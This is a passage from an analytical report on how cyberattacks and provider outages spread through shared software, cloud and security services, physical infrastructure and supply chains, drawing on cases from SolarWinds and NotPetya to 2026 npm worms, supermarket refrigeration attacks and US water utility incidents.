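In 2026 somebody published the source code of Mini Shai-Hulud, a later version of the Shai-Hulud worm. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes two waves of attacks in May to a group called TeamPCP. It adds that any competent attacker could now copy the method, which makes such attributions less certain and spares newcomers from having to write a worm themselves. *Active npm Supply Chain Attack Compromises 323 Packages* (Witts, 2026) reports that one attack on 19 May put malicious code into 639 versions of 323 packages. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that in June a related worm got into npm packages from Red Hat,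 a major Linux company.

ChainDrop, which appeared on 4 August 2026, had the widest potential reach of the worms in these accounts. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, traces it to the account of one maintainer of keyv, a popular data-storage library. Some malicious versions carried valid records of origin because they had gone through the project's real release process.

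Microsoft found more than 400 infected packages from unconnected publishers. Muncaster reported over 430 on the second day. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* says the security company Aikido later counted at least 868 packages in more than 1,380 versions.

The two billion figure is the number of times people and automated systems normally install those packages in a month, not the number of infections. One project may download the same package many times a day. Keyv and three related packages account for about 1.7 billion of these installs, so the hundreds of other packages added little to the worm's potential reach.

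*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers used stolen access keys in October 2026 to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. The infected versions appeared on PyPI, a collection of Python packages, and on Docker, a service that distributes ready-to-run software.

In November the main target was GitHub, where programmers store and share code in folders called repositories. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 9 November that tens of thousands of repositories, including some of Uber's, contained malicious files. *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a count of at least 1,806 repositories in which the malicious code ran. The two reports may concern the same campaign, so adding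 their figures could count some repositories twice. *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another campaign, which is linked to North Korea.

It is unclear how much of this activity comes from small groups. Amazon attributed the surge in attacks on open-source software to North Korean hackers (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*), whereas Unit 42 blames TeamPCP for the May worms. Both may be right about different attacks.

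### Exposed, compromised and harmed

Headlines about supply-chain attacks usually give the number of organisations or devices *exposed*, meaning those that had the vulnerable or malicious code. Usually fewer are *compromised*, meaning that an intruder used the code against them. Fewer still suffer serious harm, such as a long stoppage or the loss of sensitive data.

| Case | Exposed | Known to be compromised | Serious harm |
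|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies | Espionage, with little disruption |
| Log4Shell | Millions of devices or more | No reliable count | No significant attack on critical infrastructure known by July 2022 |
| MOVEit | About 3,000 servers visible online | Over 2,700 organisations, including clients of MOVEit users | Theft of data on over 90 million people |
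| XZ Utils | Mostly users of test versions of Linux | None | None known |
| ChainDrop | Users of packages with two billion monthly installs | Over 400 packages, or 868 by a later count | No public total |

The SolarWinds figures, which the White House gave in February 2021, imply that the intruders pursued about 0.6% of the organisations that received the update. Spying on an organisation takes skilled people and time, and spies who break into more organisations are more likely to get caught. An attacker who wanted only to destroy data would have had less reason to be selective, so the low percentage is weak evidence about what such an attacker could do with the same access.

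The MOVEit figures, which come largely from a tally by the security company Emsisoft, show the opposite pattern. Nearly as many organisations lost data as there were vulnerable servers, because a single server could hold the files of many clients. The number of vulnerable servers was therefore a poor guide to how many people the theft affected. Most victims could still operate, as is usual when thieves only copy data.

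A flaw in shared software can take organisations a lot of time to deal with even if no attacker exploits it against them. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined Log4Shell in 2022, reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board also found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, but it lacked complete data because most organisations did not have to report such attacks.

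For the npm worms, package counts are an even weaker measure of harm. An infected package adds one to the total whether it was online briefly and nobody installed it, or a large company installed it on a machine that held the keys to its cloud accounts. Unit 42 describes the developers and companies downstream of ChainDrop as "potentially exposed".

Stolen credentials can also cause harm later and elsewhere, because they work until their owner replaces them. BeyondMachines links the second Shai-Hulud wave in November 2025 directly to a theft of developers' credentials that August.

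## Service providers on which whole industries depend

Organisations share services as well as software. A company's website may run on Amazon's computers, its staff may log in through Microsoft, and its invoices may pass through a firm its customers have never heard of. The company cannot repair any of these services itself, just as PayPal could not repair Dyn.

A provider is a *single point of failure* if its loss stops everything that depends on it. A provider with many customers is one only if those customers have no substitute they could switch to in time and a fault can spread through the provider's operation instead of staying in one building.

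### Where the dependence lies

Cloud hosting companies rent out computers, storage and databases. They divide their data centres into regions so that a failure in one leaves the others running, but *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) points out that customers often concentrate their most important work in a few preferred regions.

Identity services verify who is making a request before granting access. If an identity service fails, nobody can reach the systems behind it, even if those systems still work. On 12 June 2025, a bug crashed the service that checks requests to Google Cloud. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), the outage lasted seven hours, affected more than 70 Google services and spread to Spotify, OpenAI and Cloudflare. Cloudflare serves a large part of the web, so a company that buys nothing from Google can still depend on it.

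Other providers direct internet traffic, as Dyn did, or deliver it. Cloudflare's main product is a *reverse proxy*, which sits between a website and its visitors, blocks hostile traffic and passes on the rest. When the proxy fails, visitors see an error page even if the website's own server is working.

Security software runs on the customer's machines, but its maker updates it remotely. It needs deep access to the operating system to catch malware, and frequent updates to recognise new attacks. A bad update can therefore crash large numbers of computers within minutes.

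Some providers matter to only one industry. A US clinic may treat patients insured by dozens of companies, and it can send all its bills to a clearing house, which passes them on to the insurers. This saves work for everyone, but it also makes thousands of clinics and insurers depend on the same company.

### How concentrated the markets are

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon took 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a combined 61%, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share was also 61% in 2023, then 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025 (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025), so the market is no more concentrated than it was three years ago. But quarterly spending rose from $68 billion to $168 billion over those three years, and the three companies' portion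 rose from about $41 billion to about $102 billion.

Cloudflare dominates the market for reverse proxies. On 16 July 2026, 23.9% of all websites used its reverse proxy, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). Those sites made up 83.9% of all sites using a reverse proxy service that the survey could identify. An earlier W3Techs count (2025) put Cloudflare at 20.9% of all websites and its nearest rival, Amazon, at 1.6%.

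Market share is only a rough measure of dependence. Counting websites gives an abandoned blog the same weight as a bank, while measuring spending gives little weight to a cheap database that an airline cannot fly without. CrowdStrike had 15% of its market in 2023, according to figures from the research firm Gartner in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but its faulty update hit every airline in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, and roughly three-quarters of the top banks and healthcare organisations. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributes the broad impact of the 8.5 million crashes to CrowdStrike's wide use by enterprises that run critical services.

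### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The update CrowdStrike released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July was a data file describing suspicious behaviour for its software to detect. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in a checking tool let the faulty file through. The software on customers' machines loaded the file and tried to read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but neither safeguard covered this kind of data file.

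The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that came online later but did not fix the ones that had already crashed. Staff had to restart the crashed machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* explains that many organisations encrypt their disks in case of theft, so they also needed a key for each machine, and some could not easily retrieve their keys. Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working on the recovery (Microsoft, 2024). Six days after the crash, more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*.

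*CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500*, an analysis by the insurance firm Parametrix, estimates that the companies on that list, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Computer Weekly gives Parametrix's figures as $860 million for six airlines and $36 million for 130 manufacturers. Relative to annual revenue, the airlines lost more than 400 times as much. A likely reason is that a factory can often make up a morning's lost production, whereas an airline that cancels a flight has to refund or rebook every passenger.

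The worldwide loss must have been higher than $5.4 billion, since that figure leaves out smaller companies and most firms outside the United States. The figure is also a modeled estimate, not a sum of reported losses. Delta's chief executive put the airline's loss at $500 million, more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all six airlines, though Delta was preparing to sue at the time.

The harm to hospital patients is harder to establish. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to look for hospital systems that had stopped responding, and found disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 US hospitals. Of these services, 58.5% either had no clinical role or could not be classified from outside.

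### Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, late 2025

The Amazon outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in Northern Virginia, the most popular region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automated system that keeps the internet address of a database service, DynamoDB, up to date. Two copies of an updating program were running at once. One was behind schedule and replaced the current list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB's address entry empty, so programs could not look up where the database was.

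Engineers restored the entry after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption went on for another 12 hours. Many other AWS services use DynamoDB, including the system that manages Amazon's physical servers. While the database was unavailable, that system lost its record of which servers it controlled. It then tried to re-register so many of them at once that the attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually got the system working by limiting new requests and restarting it in parts. Later that morning, automated health checks took working machines out of service because the machines had not yet received their network settings.

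Customers could not start new servers for much of this time, but servers already running stayed up. Callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service got busy tones or silence. Some customers could not sign in, and for nearly three hours nobody could open a support case. The support system had switched to another region as designed, but wrong account information then caused it to block legitimate users. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies.

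Allianz Commercial's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) says the outage affected over 1,000 companies. Parametrix estimated US companies' direct losses at $500 million to $650 million, about a tenth of its estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike update.

Cloudflare's outage came a month later, on 18 November. A change to the permissions on one of its databases made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated traffic. Cloudflare distributes this file to its whole network every few minutes. The new version exceeded a size limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed. Many of the websites behind Cloudflare showed error pages, and most staff at companies that used Cloudflare to check logins could not sign in.

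The failures began at 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an earlier version of the file, and everything worked by 17:06. Cloudflare (2025) called it the company's worst outage since 2019. Its engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because only some of the database machines that produced the file had received the change, so some versions were good and others bad. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down at the same time by coincidence.

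### Why customers stay

An outage can last longer or shorter for a customer than it does for the provider. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) separates three lengths of time. *T* is how long the provider is down, *U* is how long the customer needs to get a backup plan working, and *V* is the extra time the customer needs to return to normal once the service is back. If the backup fully replaces the service, the customer's disruption *D* is:

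$$D = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } U < T \\ T + V & \text{if } U \ge T \end{cases}$$

Suppose a customer needs eight hours to switch to a backup, or two hours to recover after the service returns if it has no backup. In an outage as long as Cloudflare's, the backup would come too late to help. In one as long as Amazon's, it would cut the disruption from about 16.5 hours to eight. In a two-month outage, it would prevent almost all of the disruption. A company that has experienced only short outages may reasonably decide that a second provider is not worth the money.

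Most of Dyn's customers seem to have decided not to switch providers or add a second one after the attack in 2016. *No Time for Downtime* (2022) tracked about 168,000 of them. Among those with websites in the world's top 100, 40% switched or added one, compared with only 15% in the top 500,000. Cloudflare's share of websites has also grown since its outage.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, owned by the insurance group UnitedHealth, is the largest processor of medical claims in the United States. Hospitals and doctors used it to bill insurers, and pharmacies used it to check at the counter what a customer's insurance would pay. In February 2024 the ransomware group Blackcat got into its network, and UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to contain the attack.

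The hospitals' own computers still worked, but the hospitals did not get paid because their bills no longer reached insurers. *Third-Party Access Cybersecurity Threats and Precautions* reports that patients faced long delays in getting care and medicines, and that some had to pay for treatment themselves. HHS (2024), the US health department, called the attack a direct threat to "critically needed patient care". In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% said the attack had directly affected patient care. By mid-April UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6 billion to providers that were short of cash.

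UnitedHealth restored most of Change's systems by late April, about two months after the attack, according to *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024), a guide from the AAFP, an association of family doctors. The guide, updated in June 2026, reports that practices were still dealing with financial and legal consequences. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but one of the attackers kept a copy of the stolen data and took it to a second gang, which made its own demands.

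The most quoted figure for this attack is the 192.7 million people whose personal information it affected. NTD's *Hack at UnitedHealth’s Tech Unit Impacted 192.7 Million People* describes the attack as the largest healthcare data breach in the United States to date. The figure doesn't measure the interruption of care, and nobody has a comparable count of patients who went without treatment or medicine.

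### From accident to attack

Accidental outages are good evidence of how much depends on a provider, because customers lose the same service whatever the cause. They are weaker evidence of how long an attack would last.

| Event | Provider corrected the original fault after | Service largely restored after |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike (accident) | 78 minutes | About six days |
| AWS (accident) | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14.5 hours |
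| Cloudflare (accident) | 3 hours 10 minutes | Under 6 hours |
| Change Healthcare (attack) | No comparable step | About two months |

A provider that accidentally breaks its own system can look up what it changed, and it usually still has the previous version. After an attack, it doesn't know what else the intruders altered, so it has to check its systems before reconnecting them. The intruders may also have locked or destroyed the data it needs to recover. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced by an attack to work without their normal systems do so for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of $10 million. One attack and three accidents are too few for a reliable comparison of recovery times, but those hospitals also needed weeks rather than hours. Physical damage also takes a long time to repair, as when drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in the United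 Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026.

However, all three accidents began with access that an attacker would first have to gain. CrowdStrike's customers had already given its updates deep access to their machines, and Cloudflare's file came from a system that its whole network trusted. An outsider would have to take control of such a system unnoticed and get past checks meant to stop unauthorised changes. The SolarWinds intruders did something similar, but they worked for a state. The accidents therefore show what could happen if an attacker had privileged access, but not how often an attacker could get it.

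Large providers are also better defended than most of their customers. They can afford specialists who watch for intruders day and night, which a dental practice or a small town cannot. Moving to a large provider may therefore make each customer safer and still make a very large failure possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 firms run their own servers and each has a 5% chance of a serious outage in any year. On average, 50 of them have one each year, at different times. If they all move to a provider with a 1% chance of failing in any year, the average falls to ten a year, but all 1,000 firms now have their outages at the same time, about once a century. Every firm may be better off, but the country may be worse off if all its hospitals are among the 1,000, because they would all lose service at once.

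Large providers can also have weak defences. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details to enter Change's network through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. UnitedHealth's policy required that second check on internet-facing systems, but the company had not yet applied it to this one.

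## From computers to physical services: power, water, fuel and food

An intrusion can stop a physical service directly, by interfering with the equipment that does the physical work, or indirectly, through the business systems around it. During the Change Healthcare outage, for example, pharmacies had medicines on the shelf, but patients waited for them because staff could not check what the insurer would pay.

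### Two routes to a stoppage

Small computers called *controllers* read sensors and turn equipment on and off, including pumps in a waterworks, switches in an electrical substation and freezers in a shop. An intruder who can command a controller can stop the pump or warm the freezer. Locking the staff out may be enough to interrupt the service, because operators who cannot see what the equipment is doing may have to shut it down or run it by hand.

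An attack on an operator's business computers can stop a physical service without damaging the equipment. The operator needs those computers to take orders, plan deliveries, record how much each customer received and send bills. Without them, it may be unable to run safely or to charge for what it supplies. It may also shut down the equipment as a precaution while it finds out how far the intruders have got.

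Cyberattacks have disrupted both payment and refrigeration in Swedish supermarkets. The 2021 attack on Kaseya disabled the tills of the Coop chain, and hundreds of shops closed because customers could not pay. In November 2026 attackers reached the refrigeration systems of what retailers called a "limited number" of smaller Swedish stores and ruined stock. The attack that disabled the tills closed far more shops, even though the food in them stayed cold.

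### Supermarket refrigeration in October and November 2026

The 2026 attack in Sweden was part of the second of two waves. The first hit France overnight on Sunday 11 October. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites a count of about 300 affected Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 affected Coopérative U stores. Coopérative U's chief executive called the attack unprecedented. Fresh food spoiled, and *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* (CBS News, 2026) reported fires. The Paris prosecutor's office later put the number of victims at around 700.

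The second wave came in the early hours of Monday 2 November. Martin (2026), in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*, reported that it hit more than 50 stores in Belgium and over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, as well as the Swedish stores. A day later, Coker (2026), in *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*, listed nine countries, adding Finland, Italy and Portugal, and mentioned a couple of cases in the UK. Some of the food was lost because stores removed it as a precaution. The Irish chain SuperValu, for example, cleared chilled and frozen food from 13 stores.

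In France, the attackers got in through refrigeration controllers exposed to the internet. The country's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, knew of attacks on several brands. Danfoss and Copeland, two manufacturers whose equipment was among the systems hit in November, said the devices were mainly discontinued products that no longer received security updates. A Belgian installation firm said its affected units needed physical modifications because a software update alone would not fix them.

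This was a common-cause failure. Each store had its own vulnerable controller, so a store that had replaced its controller or disconnected it from the internet would have kept its food even if other stores lost theirs.

European law did little to make manufacturers help. Martin reports that nothing currently obliges them to repair the products hit in these attacks. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require them to support a product for a period that reflects its expected lifetime. In 2025 Danfoss gave European legislation as a reason for ending all support for its older products, because continuing it would have brought new legal duties.

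By early November nobody had claimed responsibility for either wave, and no government had named a culprit. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, suspected a state posing as a criminal, and told Sabin (2026, *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*) that Russia was a reasonable first suspect. Others suggested Iran. Belgium's cybersecurity centre warned that the attackers may never be identified. It is also unclear whether the same people carried out both waves. The attacks show that somebody could reach hundreds of sites in a night, but until the attackers are identified, they are weak evidence about what small groups can do.

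The attacks were widespread, but at most sites they only spoiled a load of stock. The French retailers have several thousand stores between them, so most of their customers could shop as usual, and the rest could usually go elsewhere. No country ran short of food, although the EU's agriculture commissioner spoke of empty shelves and a deliberate attempt to disrupt the food supply. Refrigerators also hold things that are harder to replace than groceries, and Sabin reports that the attacks affected French blood banks too.

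### Attacks on power, fuel and water

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known malware to have destroyed machinery. By the usual estimate, it wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran, and Iran replaced them within months. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The security company Symantec traced its development back to 2005, and its builders reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type. Stuxnet also infected about 100,000 computers around the world but did very little to them, because its builders had written it to damage the equipment at one plant.

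In December 2015 intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, after spending at least six months inside the networks of the regional power companies. Staff restored supply by hand at the substations within one to six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their grids manually for much longer. A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the Kyiv attackers had also tried to damage equipment but failed. The United States has charged officers of Russian military intelligence over both attacks.

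The attackers who caused Colonial Pipeline's shutdown in May 2021 needed no knowledge of pipelines. A criminal ransomware group called DarkSide got into the company's business network, and there is no public evidence that it reached the pipeline's controls. Colonial chose to stop the pipeline, which normally carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Colonial's chief executive told Congress that the company wanted to keep the malware from spreading to the controls. Press reports said the billing system was also down, so the company could not be sure of charging customers correctly. The pipeline restarted after five days, but by then panic buying had emptied thousands of petrol stations. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million.

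In July 2026, attackers disrupted US water utilities through their control equipment. A joint notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), reported incidents in at least seven states since 27 July. Some utilities lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and there was some flooding. CISA (2026) added that some utilities told customers to boil their water and ran their equipment by hand for a sustained period.

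More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota, where the plant in the small town of Braham briefly went offline. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) reported that US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack but had not reached a definite conclusion. President Trump blamed the state's government instead.

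CISA's later account was milder. In August it said that attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water systems during July and that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Some people had to boil their water, which is consistent with CISA's statement if the agency was judging disruption nationally. The United States has about 50,000 water systems that serve homes all year, and CISA's count includes attacks that interrupted nothing. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, summarising a report by NBC News, says there was no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* credits the utilities' staff with quickly isolating the affected systems.

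| Attack | Route | Interruption of service | Lasting physical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Control equipment | Partial | About 1,000 centrifuges |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Control equipment | One to six hours | Little |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Control equipment | About an hour | None known |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Business systems | Five days | None |
| US water utilities, 2026 | Control equipment | Brief or partial where known | None known |
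| Supermarket refrigeration, 2026 | Control equipment | No public total | Spoiled stock and some fires |

The Colonial shutdown was the longest complete stoppage of an essential service in the table, and the attackers needed only the ordinary skills of a ransomware gang. So for a small group, attacking an operator's business computers is the easier way to interrupt a physical service. This also leaves the machinery intact, so the operator can restart as soon as it trusts its computers again.

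### When one service depends on another

A five-day pipeline shutdown mainly disrupts fuel supplies, but a long power cut disrupts almost every service. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a panel that advises the president, examined such a power cut in its 2018 study *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*. The study considered an outage beyond modern experience, lasting weeks or months over a wide area, with a cyberattack as one possible cause.

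The study warned that a hospital could be among the first to get its electricity back and still be unable to function because its water and sewage services were down, as Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, recounts. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a hospital loses several essential services at the same moment. It has reserves of service *i* that last for a time *B*ᵢ, and the normal supply returns after a time *T*ᵢ. The hospital cannot operate at time *t* if, for at least one service:

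$$B_i < t < T_i$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has generator fuel for four days and stored water for one. Mains electricity returns after three days and mains water after six. The hospital never loses power, but it has to close after one day for lack of water and stay closed for five. Giving it priority for electricity would not shorten the closure, which lasts until the water returns.

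Services can also depend on each other, so that a failure in one disrupts another and that disruption makes the first failure worse. In February 2021, during a severe cold spell in Texas, frozen equipment and power cuts reduced the supply of natural gas. Gas-fired power stations then ran short of fuel, which made the power cuts worse. Water plants lost power, pipes burst, and roughly 14 million people had to boil their water. No attacker was involved, but any large loss of power can lead to this kind of escalating failure.

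The NIAC admitted that these dependencies are poorly understood, including how long different services could keep running without electricity. Many values of *B* in the model above are therefore unknown, so nobody can say with confidence which service would fail first. Some operators may have larger reserves than planners assume, and others may rely on a fuel delivery that would not arrive because the supplier had no power either.

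William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse University, told Skinner that a successful attack on part of the US grid could leave customers without power for days or weeks. Both Ukrainian outages lasted only hours, so past attacks on electricity do not yet support this judgement.

### Why lasting physical damage has been rare

Few attacks besides Stuxnet are publicly known to have destroyed industrial machinery. In 2014 the German government's information security office reported that intruders had caused massive damage at an unnamed steelworks. Far more often, operators have restarted their equipment after regaining control of it.

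One reason is that equipment varies, although experts disagree about how much this helps. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the water utilities hit in 2026 all used the same equipment, so the same weaknesses should in theory exist in all 50 states. John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, argued in SecureWorld that a successful attack on one small utility does not pose a broad public threat, because water systems are so spread out and different from one another.

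Both can be right, because Corman is talking about the controllers and Gallagher about the systems they run. The same model of controller may run a pump in one town and only report the level of a tank in another. The FBI and EPA found that the effect on each victim depended on what the controller did, which of two models it was and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Shared controllers therefore let an attack reach more plants, but its effects vary from plant to plant. Gallagher's argument is weaker where one contractor has set up many utilities the same way. The notice warns that such similarities may help attackers repeat a successful attack.

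Manual operation helps because many pumps and switches still work without a computer, as they did in Ukraine. Many plants also have safety devices that do not depend on the main controls, such as relief valves that open when the pressure gets too high, regardless of the controller's commands. In 2017 intruders tampered with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which caused the system to shut the plant down.

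Independent devices matter most when operators' screens are unreliable. A mechanical valve will still open when staff do not know they need to switch to manual operation. In July 2026 CISA reported that Iranian hackers had altered controllers in a way that let equipment become unsafe without alerting anyone.

To cause lasting damage, someone who gets into a controller also has to understand the process it runs, and often the particular plant. Stuxnet's builders apparently spent years learning this. Stopping a pump or spoiling food takes much less knowledge. An analyst at WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, described the tactics used against utilities in 2026 as unsophisticated.

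Some experts think AI is reducing the skill needed for cyberattacks. Emerson Brooking, a specialist in international security, told Skinner that AI tools allow more people than ever to find and exploit vulnerabilities, potentially against hundreds of targets at once. Sabin describes AI tools that automate work once done by skilled hackers. These examples concern breaking into computer networks, so they are stronger evidence that AI can help attackers reach more targets than that it can replace an engineer's knowledge of a power station. Attackers may not need AI even to reach many targets if the equipment is old and exposed. Sabin found no clear evidence that the refrigeration attackers had used it.

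## How losses pass from firm to firm and through the banks

Much of the financial loss from a large cyberattack can fall on firms whose own computers and machinery still work. Gofman (2020), discussing the economic study *Pirates without Borders*, lists three ways an attack on one firm can hurt others. The firm may buy less from suppliers and deliver less to customers. It may also give customers less credit and ask suppliers for more credit. Finally, the damage can spread between the firms' computer systems. NotPetya, the malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine in June 2017, spread losses through both infected networks and missed deliveries.

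### From an accounting program to the docks

Linkos Group, a small family-run company in Kyiv, makes M.E.Doc, an accounting program that nearly everyone who files taxes in Ukraine uses. According to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), Russian military hackers took over the company's update servers in spring 2017. This gave them a hidden way into thousands of computers that ran M.E.Doc, and on 27 June they used it to release NotPetya.

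Inside an organisation, NotPetya spread by itself. It broke into unpatched Windows machines, collected passwords from their memory, and used those passwords to enter patched ones. A company with only a few unpatched computers could therefore lose nearly all its machines. The ransom demand was a pretence, since no key existed that could unlock them. One large Ukrainian bank lost its network in 45 seconds, and a senior Ukrainian official estimated that the attack wiped a tenth of the country's computers.

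NotPetya spread from Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies. Maersk, the world's largest container shipping company, had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Odesa office, which was enough to infect its network worldwide. The computers on Maersk's ships kept working, but its port terminals lost the software that told them what each ship was carrying. Gates and cranes stopped at 17 of the company's 76 terminals. At the terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey, which handles about 3,000 trucks on a good day, trucks queued for miles until police told the drivers to leave.

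Truckers and cargo owners could not get their containers in or out, even though the malware had not infected their own computers. Owners had to find space on other ships at last-minute prices, pay for air freight or wait. Refrigerated containers needed somewhere to plug in before the food spoiled. One freight forwarder told WIRED that some containers he had sent that day stayed lost for three months.

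Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of the roughly 150 that controlled who could log in to what. Each of these held a copy of the others' data, which protected Maersk against losing any one of them but not against losing them all at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. An employee flew its hard drive to Nigeria, and a colleague took it from there to London.

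After the NotPetya attack, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, according to BleepingComputer's *Maersk Reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers to Recover From NotPetya Attack* (2018). The company's chairman said that shipping volume had dropped by only 20% because staff and customers handled the remaining shipments by hand. The drug company Merck, another victim, had still not resumed making some of its products a month after the attack.

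### What NotPetya cost

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) collects the costs that eight listed companies reported. WIRED published its own list a year after the attack.

| Company | Cost according to Crosignani and colleagues | Cost according to WIRED |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | $870 million |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | $400 million |
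| Saint-Gobain (construction) | Not included | About $400 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | $250–300 million |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | $129 million |
| Nuance (dictation software) | $92 million | Not included |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Not included |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Not included |

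Merck's lower figure covers 2017 only. Taking the higher figure for each company, the total is about $2.4 billion.

The most quoted estimate for the whole attack is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to WIRED. The companies in the table account for only about a quarter of that total, so the rest would have to come from Ukrainian organisations, firms that do not publish their losses, or customers and suppliers. The WIRED article gives no method or breakdown, so readers cannot check how much the White House assigned to each group, and the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

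Company figures have gaps too. Most of the Maersk staff who spoke to WIRED suspected that the company had understated its loss. The head of a trucking association at the New Jersey port estimated that truckers and their firms lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody reimbursed. Maersk did compensate many of its direct customers, including one who received a seven-figure sum for a chartered jet. Adding such a customer's loss to Maersk's counts the same money twice. Some victims also fought their insurers over who should pay.

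### A small team with a state behind it

In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), four of them developed parts of NotPetya. No trial has tested the charges, although US intelligence agencies had already blamed Russia's military in 2018.

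The indictment puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, Heritage Valley, runs two hospitals in Pennsylvania. For about a week it lost its computer systems for surgery, radiology and heart patients, and it lost its administrative systems for almost a month.

Four developers are a small team, although the indictment also mentions unnamed accomplices. They could reuse the leaked Windows exploit behind WannaCry and a password tool that a French researcher had published years earlier. But they worked for a military agency that could pay them for months of preparation, and they ran little risk of arrest while they stayed in Russia. NotPetya therefore shows that a few people can cause billions of dollars in losses, but it is weak evidence that they could do so without a state's support.

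Many experts see the victims outside Ukraine as collateral damage, but Craig Williams of the technology company Cisco thinks Russia meant to punish anyone who did business there.

### What the victims' customers lost

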